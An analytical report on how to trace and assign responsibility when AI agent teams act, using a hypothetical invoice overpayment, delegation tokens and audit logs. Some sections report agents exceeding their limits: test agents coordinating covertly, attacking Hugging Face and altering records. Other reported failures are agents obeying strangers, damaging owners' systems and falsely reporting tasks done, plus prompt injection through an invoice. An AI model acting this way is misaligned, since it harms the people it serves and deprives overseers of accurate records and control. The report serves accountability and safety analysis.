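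A more useful report separates the causes by what each contributed. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a tool that lists a primary cause, any secondary causes and its confidence in the result. For the Hong Kong invoice, the manager could list the misreading at step 12 as the earliest mistake that changed the outcome, step 15 as a missed chance to catch it, and the lack of a currency rule as the condition that allowed both. The software vendor could check the findings using the replay results for each, though these wouldn't settle which company should be held responsible for the missing rule.

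## Keeping records that link actions to people

A replay can show the finance manager that the price checker's misreading led to the overpayment, but not who allowed the payment agent to send 78,000 US dollars without asking anyone. To find that out, the manufacturer needs a record that links each action to the people responsible for it. As with the list of agents, the harness has to produce this record during the run.

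### What to record for each action

The record of an action such as the transfer needs to show which agent took it, what created that agent, whose authority it acted under, which permissions it held and what instruction it was following. Each running copy of an agent, or instance, needs its own identifier. A role name like "payment agent" isn't enough, because a team may run several agents with the same role or restart one that has stalled.

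Suppose the finance director had authorized the clerk to start purchasing runs that pay up to 100,000 US dollars. The delegation chain for the payment would then look like this:

| From | To | Instruction | Permissions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Clerk | Have supplier invoices checked and paid | Start runs that pay up to 100,000 US dollars |
| Clerk | Orchestrator | Check and pay this invoice | Read documents, create agents, pay up to 100,000 US dollars |
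| Orchestrator | Payment agent | Send 78,000 US dollars to the supplier | Pay up to 100,000 US dollars |

With this record, the clerk can prove that she didn't set the limit. The last row also shows a weakness in the team's design. The orchestrator passed on its whole spending limit for a task that needed one payment to one supplier.

The price checker is missing from the table because it had no authority over the money. The orchestrator passed the checker's mistake to the payment agent as information. The manufacturer therefore also needs a record of which results each agent used, such as the graph that SymTrace saves for replays. An investigator needs both records, because they would miss step 12 if they had only the chain of authority and might never ask who set the limit if they had only the flow of information.

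Many systems don't create a record of authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes implicit delegation, where the system infers authority from an instruction or a session, from explicit delegation, which produces something an auditor can inspect, such as a token. It also separates permissions limited to particular operations, amounts and times from general permissions that an agent can reuse for any task. If the purchasing team used the manufacturer's bank password, its authority would be implicit and unlimited, and the bank's records would show only that the manufacturer had paid.

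Such a team could also become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice might cause the payment agent to send money to another account. The bank would receive a valid request from the manufacturer, and only a record of the instruction would show that it came from the supplier.

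### Signed permissions that shrink at each handover

Digital signatures make a delegation record hard to forge. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for agent teams in the US federal government, turns each handover into a signed token:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, hₚ, t_exp, sig)

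The token, identified by id, passes authority from src to dst. The set σ contains the permitted actions, π contains the policy rules that apply, and ι holds the intent, both as text and as a list of numbers representing its meaning. The token expires at t_exp, and sig is its signature. The entry hₚ is a hash of the previous token, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered that token.

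A series of tokens is a delegation chain if a human user sent the first token, each token's recipient is the sender of the next, and every token after the first contains the hash of the one before it. An auditor can then trace a transfer back to the clerk who sent the first token.

These conditions alone don't limit what the orchestrator can give away. For that, each token's permissions must be a subset of the previous token's:

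σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this rule attenuation. The chain in the table satisfies it because the payment agent's limit was no higher than the orchestrator's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which an agent may pass on only the permissions that the subtask requires.

Existing standards can keep part of this record. Many websites use OAuth to give an application limited access to a user's account without the password. Its Token Exchange extension can list every party acting on the user's behalf. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording who delegated to whom doesn't narrow the permissions passed on, and that the extension doesn't calculate smaller permissions at each handover. The extension also doesn't take account of what an agent has already done with its permissions.

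Narrower permissions would have prevented the overpayment only if the payment limit had not depended on the orchestrator's reading of the invoice. An orchestrator that read the total as 78,000 US dollars would have set the limit at that amount. A limit taken from the purchase order would have been about 10,000 US dollars, and the payment tool would have refused the transfer.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem more generally. When a model chooses the permissions for a task, cryptography can prevent later handovers from expanding them, but it can't ensure that the model chose well. Among the systems the survey covers, CAPMAS uses macaroons, which are tokens that let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. MiniScope makes requests on the agent's behalf so that the agent never sees a reusable password. SUDP ties a user's approval to a standardized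 description of the operation. If the clerk had approved 78,000 Hong Kong dollars under a system like SUDP, nobody could have used her approval for a transfer in US dollars.

Permissions can also come with conditions. *Overlaying Governance* describes delegation that an agent can pass on only a fixed number of times and delegation that requires several people's approval. If the manufacturer had required two of its three managers to approve any payment above 20,000 US dollars, the correct sum would have gone through automatically, but the wrong one would have gone to two managers, who could have questioned it.

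Actions that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. One agent might have good reason to update a supplier's bank details, and another to pay that supplier, but the combination is a common form of fraud. *Bounded Agents* therefore keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations. Before a transfer, the system in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves the sum against both the per-payment limit and the overall limit, then issues a single-use credential, so two payment agents couldn't both spend the last of the same budget. The system also looks up an agent's authority in the same company record that sets human employees' authority, so an auditor has only one place to check.

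Permissions also have to end. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes cancelling active tokens along the whole chain when a monitor flags suspicious behavior. This is more complicated when agents are shared. Suppose the contract reader works for both the purchasing and legal departments, and the manufacturer stops the purchasing run. The survey describes VERA, a system that would let the reader keep working for the legal department because that authorization doesn't depend on the purchasing run. The log should record when each permission was cancelled so that an investigator can tell whether it was still valid when an agent used it.

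Payment companies have started to build signed delegation into their products. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorization as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for agent checkout, and Visa has one that lets merchants verify an agent. A mandate to pay the Hong Kong supplier 78,000 US dollars would have been valid. The clerk might have noticed the currency if she had been required to read and sign the mandate herself. If the harness signed for her automatically, the signature would be weak evidence of what she had intended.

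The hardest part of the problem is ensuring that a payment with a valid signature is the one the person intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the token format matters less than finding an enforceable way to connect a request in ordinary language to the agents' decisions and the final action. For example, "Check and pay this invoice" doesn't specify a currency, so something has to interpret it before anyone can sign a precise permission.

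### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US standards institute, is still working on basic questions about agent identity. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

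Accountability probably requires both a permanent identity, which can identify the operator, the program and the model version, and a temporary one, which distinguishes the payment agent in Tuesday's run from the one in Wednesday's. An investigator needs the temporary identity to separate two instances that made different decisions, and the permanent one to trace an instance to its operator after the run has ended.

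Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. For now, an operator setting up a team has to choose among competing designs and may have to change the team's identifiers later.

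### Shared trace formats and protected logs

A purchasing run may pass through software from several companies, each with its own logs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for monitoring software, provides a common format. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has its own identifier, the trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. If the vendor's harness and the manufacturer's payment tool both use this format and pass the identifiers along, an investigator can join their records into one tree.

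OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give common names to operations such as creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool. Field names have changed between versions, so a log should record which version it uses. Zhang's format for orchestration traces covers some of the same events.

A parent identifier shows which operation started another, but it doesn't show that anyone had permission to start it. One solution is to record the delegation token's identifier in every span. The span for the transfer would then point to the token that authorized the transfer, and the tokens would lead back through the orchestrator to the clerk and the finance director.

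The operator should store these logs where the agents can't write. The harness can send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones, and the agents should have no password for that service. If each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, then after someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The operator could still rewrite its log from that point on, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor or the supplier.

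Protected storage proves only that an entry hasn't changed since it arrived. If the harness recorded the wrong currency or never sent an entry, the log would still be wrong or incomplete. Comparing the log with the bank's record of payments would catch some of these errors, because neither the agents nor the manufacturer controls the bank's record.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another,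 sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Even finding out which agent had sent a message was difficult. The agents had chosen their own names, and the investigators weren't sure at first that a name always referred to the same agent. They also mistook the name of the most important coordinating agent for a phase of a project.

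The investigators needed better records to trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and selecting transcripts by who took part worked much better than selecting them by what looked suspicious. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. When the investigators took 15 messages about the attack, they could match only three to an agent in that set, and a more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. OpenAI later added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for agents that had used the message board. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, the investigators could trace almost any message to its sender. They estimate that the agents in this larger collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

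Tracing the messages also showed how agents had passed work to one another. During its active periods, the coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often handed parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work passed down from the coordinating agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%, but this one agent clearly had a large influence.

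OpenAI had given the agents their test tasks, but no one had told the coordinating agent to make those assignments. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken them for instructions. They also report that, according to one researcher, the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. *SentinelAgent* would have rejected such a chain because it requires the first token in a chain to come from a human user. But this rule works only where software checks the token before carrying out an action. Nobody had planned for the message board, so it had no such check.

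By July 13, nineteen agents had published keys that let others verify the signatures on their messages. A signature could show which agent had sent an assignment, but not that the agent had the authority to give it. Any system of agent identity has to treat identity and authority separately.

Agents had altered some of the records, but according to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, the investigators did not see them succeed in editing the source of the main transcripts. Other gaps had ordinary causes. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

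Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it could see what the agents did but not whose they were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. After the agents first misbehaved, OpenAI took a week or more to discover that the attack came from its own models, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Agent identifiers would help a victim only if the agents presented them, and attacking agents may not do so. A log kept by the operator of its agents' outside connections would be more dependable, if someone reads it.

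### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to do

OpenAI invited the investigators to its offices for three two-day visits, one at the end of July and two in August. It set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from July 7 or later. OpenAI said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and that agents continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the investigation did not cover either matter.

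The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. They concerned the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. None covered which employees had approved the test or were responsible for monitoring it, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The investigation therefore linked messages to agents and agents to models, but did not link the agents' actions to people.

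OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could state whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said it had also restricted its own researchers' access.

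Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators found no clear case of an analysis agent lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed one. They checked the most important claims by hand where they could.

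Greenblatt wrote on X that the investigators learned of the coordinating agent's role only on their third visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would probably not know that one agent had passed work to so many others.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics object that OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could edit the result. In most other industries, they say, an investigation run this way couldn't be called independent. They add that METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill if they want access after the next incident. Some think the investigators should have refused to publish unless they could see how the coordination had begun. Others point to air accidents, where investigators don't need the airline's permission to look at the evidence.

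Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering their questions, extending the visits and providing more data when they asked. They defend their use of AI by saying they could not otherwise have analyzed so much material in the time they had.

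This argument justifies what the report includes better than what it leaves out. The investigators could sample and trace the records behind the main figures, and they are open about the gaps. Their report also gave the public something to compare with OpenAI's own account, which a refusal would not have done. But the critics are right that the company under investigation decided which of its actions the investigators could examine. The report does not discuss OpenAI's supervision, and that omission is not evidence that the supervision was adequate.

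Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then learn from it, and scientists with no stake in the industry could reach their own conclusions. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She concedes that the Hugging Face report fell short of this standard in places. For example, it left out the prompts for the analysis agents, though it included an appendix on methods.

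Giving investigators more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable, it explained, but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of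 it.

### Access for future investigations

Before the investigation at OpenAI, METR had proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. Investigators would ask what the agents did and why, whether the behavior came from a particular part of training, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. The Decoder's account of the proposal lists the access investigators would need, and the researchers at OpenAI had only some of it.

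| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since the origin of the behavior in training was out of scope |
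| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR accepts that narrower investigations can be useful for establishing basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. A fuller investigation could also include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behavior changes. These tests would be expensive for a large model.

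Access to running models matters most for finding causes. Investigators could put the research model in similar situations many times and measure how often it joined an attack, whereas the transcripts show only what happened once. OpenAI had good reason to take the model out of use, but it says it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so supervised tests might still be possible.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting to public incident databases is voluntary, so the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Without that material, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or followed instructions from someone else.

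No AI company is likely to open its training data to the manufacturer over a disputed payment of 68,000 dollars. When the manufacturer buys the purchasing program, it could reasonably ask instead for a contract that requires the vendor to keep each run's trace, delegation tokens and exact model version for several years, and to give them to an investigator both sides accept. It should settle this before the first payment, because the vendor may have little reason to agree after an expensive mistake.

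## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users

Even with complete records, the manufacturer and the software vendor could agree on every step of the run and on who had authorized it, and still blame each other for the overpayment.

### Who could foresee it, prevent it and gain from it

A practical way to divide responsibility is to ask who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it and who gained from the run. The first two questions help determine blame, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither expect nor stop. The third matters most when nobody was at fault, because someone still has to bear the loss, and a company that profits from running agents has little excuse for leaving it to someone who had no part in the run.

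The table applies these questions to the overpayment. The tool supplier is the bank whose payment service carried out the transfer.

| Party | Could it foresee the harm? | Could it prevent the harm? | What did it gain? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only in general, since all models sometimes misread ambiguous text | Not this payment, but it could test for such errors and publish the results | A fee for running the model | Small |
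| Agent-software developer (the vendor) | Yes, since some invoices are in foreign currencies | Yes, by building in a currency check | A license fee | Large |
| Operator (the manufacturer) | Yes, since it knew it bought from Hong Kong | Yes, with a lower limit, human approval or a comparison with the purchase order | Cheaper purchasing | Large |
| User (the clerk) | Barely, since her task was to hand the invoice over | Only by stating the currency in her request | A little time | Small |
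| Tool supplier (the bank) | No, since the request was valid | Only by querying an unusually large payment | A transfer fee | None, unless it had promised such a check |

The manufacturer's share of the responsibility is probably larger than the vendor's. Only the manufacturer had the purchase order, and a payment limit based on that order would have stopped the payment whatever the reason for the wrong figure. The Hong Kong supplier was not involved with the agents, but it could have prevented the mistake simply by writing "HK$".

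*Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly proposes that when agents act through people's online accounts, responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, the platform for weak authentication, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. The overpayment fits only one item on the paper's lists, the provider's responsibility for "unsafe automation under its control". The vendor could reply that the manufacturer controlled the payment limit.

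Concentrating responsibility on one party, instead of dividing it evenly, can give that party enough reason to prevent losses. Suppose a currency check would cost the vendor $10,000 a year and prevent losses of $34,000 a year. If the five parties in the table split every loss equally, the check would save the vendor only $6,800 a year, so the vendor would not build it unless the others helped to pay. If the vendor bore the whole loss, the check would save it the full $34,000, and it would build the check without their help.

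### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the model's developer had found in testing that the model reads a bare dollar sign as US dollars even when the supplier's address is in Hong Kong, but told nobody. The developer's share of the responsibility would grow from small to large, because it knew of a specific danger that the vendor and the manufacturer didn't. If it had published the finding, much of the responsibility would move to the vendor, which could then have added a check. The vendor could pass some of it on by warning the manufacturer, but a line in the release notes would do little to excuse leaving a defect the vendor could easily have fixed.

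In another version, the program comes with an approval step for payments above 20,000 US dollars, and the manufacturer turns it off because it slows down purchasing. Most of the responsibility now falls on the manufacturer, and within the company on whoever made that decision. The vendor keeps a smaller share for the missing currency check. If the vendor had delivered the program with the step off and mentioned the setting only in an appendix to the manual, much of the responsibility would move back to the vendor.

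An approval step also has to give the approver a real chance to catch the error. A manager who sees only "78,000 US dollars" and a button can't tell that the currency is wrong. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where human operators take the blame for failures they could not prevent. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies and found that authors often call for human oversight without saying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. To hold an approver responsible, the manufacturer needs a record of what the approver saw.

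The clerk bears more responsibility if she writes, "Pay this today and don't stop to check anything," because she could foresee that skipping checks might let an error through. The manufacturer would still be largely responsible, since one sentence from a clerk should not be able to switch off a company's controls. Her instruction must also have affected the outcome. If the agents overpay just as often in replays without it, she was careless but did not cause the loss.

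### When nobody controlled or foresaw the act

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this becomes unfair once machines learn, because the maker or operator can no longer predict their behavior, even in principle. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, growing as technology becomes more complex and people control it less directly.

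In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user made a lawful request and neither knew about the copying nor supervised it. The developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang say that this gap in accountability widens into an "accountability chasm" when many agents are involved.

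People can foresee a kind of error without predicting when it will happen. A delivery company knows that some of its drivers will crash next year, though not which ones. Similarly, a manufacturer whose tests show that a team of agents misreads three invoices in a hundred can expect wrong payments, even though it can't say which invoices will cause them.

A defender of the responsibility gap can reply that this kind of foresight justifies making the manufacturer pay, but not blaming anyone. If the manufacturer had tested the team and set sensible limits, and the team still lost money, the manufacturer would owe compensation without having done anything wrong. The reply is sound, but the remaining gap is much smaller than the one Matthias describes, since someone still has to explain the harm and pay for it.

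The gap is more serious when agents do something that nobody had thought of, but surprise is an excuse only for a short time. OpenAI said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May 2026, so that part of their behavior was no longer a surprise by the time of the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Mukherjee and Chang try to close the gap by treating an AI system's design as evidence about people. They examine the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then draw a graph connecting these features to the choices of developers, operators and users. The purchasing program's lack of a currency check would count as evidence of how careful the vendor had been. This method works best for features that someone chose. It would work less well for a role that an orchestrator wrote for a subagent seconds before the transfer, although someone did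 decide to let the orchestrator write such roles.

### Many hands

Sometimes several people contribute to a harm, but none does enough to seem responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source program for running personal agents, gives an example. A user asks an agent to organize project materials and send an update, and the agent sends confidential information to the wrong group. The fault could lie with the vague request, the agent's planning, the plugin that retrieved the files or the settings that allowed the message to go out.

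*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that even one agent combines instructions from several sources, including the operator's standing prompt, the user's request, tool results and other agents. In a team, authority and knowledge are also divided among the agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* notes that an orchestrator has authority over its subagents but sees little of their reasoning, while a subagent controls its own actions but doesn't know the wider context. The purchasing team's orchestrator accepted a figure without checking it, and its payment agent could not check the sum it sent.

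A critic may say that society holds companies to account even though their actions have always involved many people, and that sharing a decision among ten people does not excuse all ten. The critic may add that good traces and delegation records would solve much of the problem, because they show what each participant contributed.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* replies that a human organization has a chain of command, which determines who bears ultimate responsibility. Among agents, the chain of command ends at an orchestrator, which can't bear any consequences. That is a good argument for naming a responsible person before the run starts. The manufacturer could name its finance director, for example, but this would be fair only if she could change the agents' settings and stop them. Otherwise she would take the blame for actions she couldn't control.

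### Position in the supply chain

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assigns responsibility by following the chain of supply. The argument rests on Promise Theory, a theory of cooperation in which independent people or programs can make promises only about their own behavior. Because nobody can force a recipient to accept what a supplier offers, Burgess's Downstream Principle places responsibility on the recipient, who chooses whether to use it.

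In an agent system, the model provider is responsible for accepting a prompt and answering it. The company that built the agent is responsible for acting on the answer, however bad it is. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user is ultimately responsible for choosing to use the service. Providers remain responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make an honest effort to deliver what they advertise. In the overpayment case, this division moves responsibility away from the model's developer and toward the vendor, the manufacturer and perhaps the clerk.

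Someone who is free to refuse a system may still be unable to judge it. The manufacturer, for example, can't inspect the model. The clerk can't even refuse a program that her employer bought. Each handover also makes checking harder. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that long chains of delegation can leave nobody accountable, because a user can't realistically audit agents several handovers away.

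Burgess answers that recipients can protect themselves by using more than one supplier. The manufacturer could use two price checkers built on different companies' models and ask a person to decide whenever they disagree. Burgess also accepts that negligence at any point in the chain can shift the blame. Using several suppliers is a fair answer for the manufacturer, which can change vendors and knows its own purchase orders better than anyone upstream. It doesn't help the clerk. It is also hard to see why her responsibility should be "final" when the owner's is already "ultimate".

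*Intelligent AI Delegation* instead proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain beyond which responsibility can't simply be passed on. There, an agent must either take on full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person. Since an agent has no money, a company would have to cover its liability. Irreversible actions such as payments would need the strictest firebreaks. In the 78,000-dollar transfer, the payment agent followed an instruction that looked harmless. A firebreak just before the transfer would have forced someone to take responsibility for the money.

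### Treating the team as a firm

When a company's product injures someone, the victim doesn't need to know which employee made the mistake. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want something similar for agents. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defense contractor's. The agent that authorized this has a name and a version number, but nobody claims it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

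One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record. An agent would need a digital certificate to spend the A-corp's money, and could pass limited permissions on to other agents. Any action under that certificate would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its authority, as an ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job.

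*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to treat a team as one actor. It argues that agents can form groups, as people do in corporations, and that such a group may have goals its members don't have. Judging each member separately would then miss what the group was doing.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that holding only humans responsible is not enough. If an employee committed a murder and the law could punish only the employer, the person best able to prevent the crime would have no reason to hold back. Agents that need their A-corp's money and computing power to reach their goals would have a reason to avoid paying damages. That may be true of agents that pursue their own aims, but the price checker misread an invoice. A fine would not make it read invoices more accurately, although it might lead the agent managing the A-corp to choose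 a better checker.

The main difficulty is limited liability. Like shareholders, an A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had put in. If the manufacturer had given its purchasing A-corp 20,000 US dollars, the transfer of 78,000 would have failed, which would have protected the manufacturer. But if the team had caused 68,000 dollars of damage to a stranger, the A-corp could have paid the stranger at most 20,000.

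Arbel and colleagues respond that owners would still lose their stake, that existing law sometimes lets courts reach an owner's other assets, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it caused problems. They add that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. That is a good point about deterrence, but a victim would still be 48,000 dollars short. Insurance or a bond, which *Delegation Rights* suggests for providers of high-risk agents, would help cover the shortfall.

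### Duties on the whole system

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, object to judging a team by its individual agents, because agents that each behave well can produce a bad result together. In their example, two agents with the same initial information may settle on a different plan depending on which one speaks first. They also cite evidence that adding more capable agents can make a group perform worse.

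A review of ten kinds of application, from software development to financial trading, found that none had safeguards against attack and seven had no way of handling uncertainty. In most, the agents coordinated only through their prompts.

The invoice calculation that failed ten times because of rounding supports their argument, because testing each agent alone would not have revealed the problem. For the purchasing team, a duty on the system could mean testing the whole team on foreign invoices and making sure that an agent or person always confirms the currency.

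However, assigning a duty to "the system" can easily leave nobody responsible for it. Hu and colleagues define responsibility as a capacity to maintain "continuous agreement with human values" while achieving the system's goals. They want measurements to support this, but it would still be hard to prove that the manufacturer had failed to maintain that agreement.

The proposal has AI moderators handle routine operations and human moderators deal with ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. But the Hong Kong invoice looked routine, so it might never have reached a human. The idea is more useful if the duty belongs to whoever puts the team together, because no one else can test the whole team. That would be the vendor if it sells a finished team, or the manufacturer if the manufacturer adds its own agents and tools.

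### *Agents of Chaos*

Most of these arguments use imagined cases, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave real agents a great deal of freedom and recorded what went wrong. They ran six agents with OpenClaw, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account, access to a chat server and permission to run commands. The agents could also rewrite their own standing instructions. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people and agents could contact it too.

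For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, damaged their owners' systems, wasted computing resources and accepted false identities. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. In five further cases, the agents mostly resisted, for example by refusing to forge an email or spread malicious instructions.

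These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, the software was at an early stage, and people started most of the agents' actions. The study therefore reveals more about agents that strangers can contact than about long runs without supervision.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". The agents they studied did not reliably act in their owners' interests, although people tend to assume that an agent's owner is responsible for it. The agents often tried to satisfy whoever was most urgent or had spoken last. A model also receives instructions and other information as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell who has the right to give it orders.

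In Shapira and colleagues' main example, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to delete an email. The agent had no tool for that, so it disabled its own email program and reported that the message was gone, although the email provider still had it. The researchers ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, noting that psychology, philosophy and law approach it differently.

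Responsibility seems clearer here than the researchers suggest. The agent had described the step as drastic and asked for confirmation, so the person who made the request could foresee the damage and stop it. The researchers also ask whether the software's developers are at fault for giving the agent unrestricted access to the system, but their description of the set-up lists this access among the project's choices. The people running the experiment are therefore at least partly responsible for that access.

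Enforcement is the harder problem. Everyone in the laboratory could find out who had made the request, but on the open internet a stranger could do the same damage under a false name and disappear, leaving the owner with the loss.

### Agents with different owners, or none

Responsibility is also harder to divide when agents with different owners influence one another. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, an outsider persuaded an agent to follow a document that the outsider could still edit. The agent then shared the document with another agent without being asked, which exposed that agent to the same manipulation. The influence was helpful in another case, where one agent warned a second about a suspicious series of requests and the second became more careful.

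There may be no attacker. Suppose the Hong Kong supplier has a billing agent, and the manufacturer's price checker asks it to confirm a total of 78,000 US dollars. The billing agent mistakes the question for a correction, changes its record to US dollars and confirms the total. Each agent now has evidence from the other company that the wrong currency is correct. Neither company chose that currency, and changing either agent's behavior would have prevented the mistake.

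Burgess's principle works well in this case, because each company can decide what its agents accept from outside. The manufacturer could have required a document that existed before its agent asked the question. The supplier could have forbidden its agent to change an invoice because of a customer's message. Neither did, so they share responsibility, even if they could not have foreseen this exact exchange.

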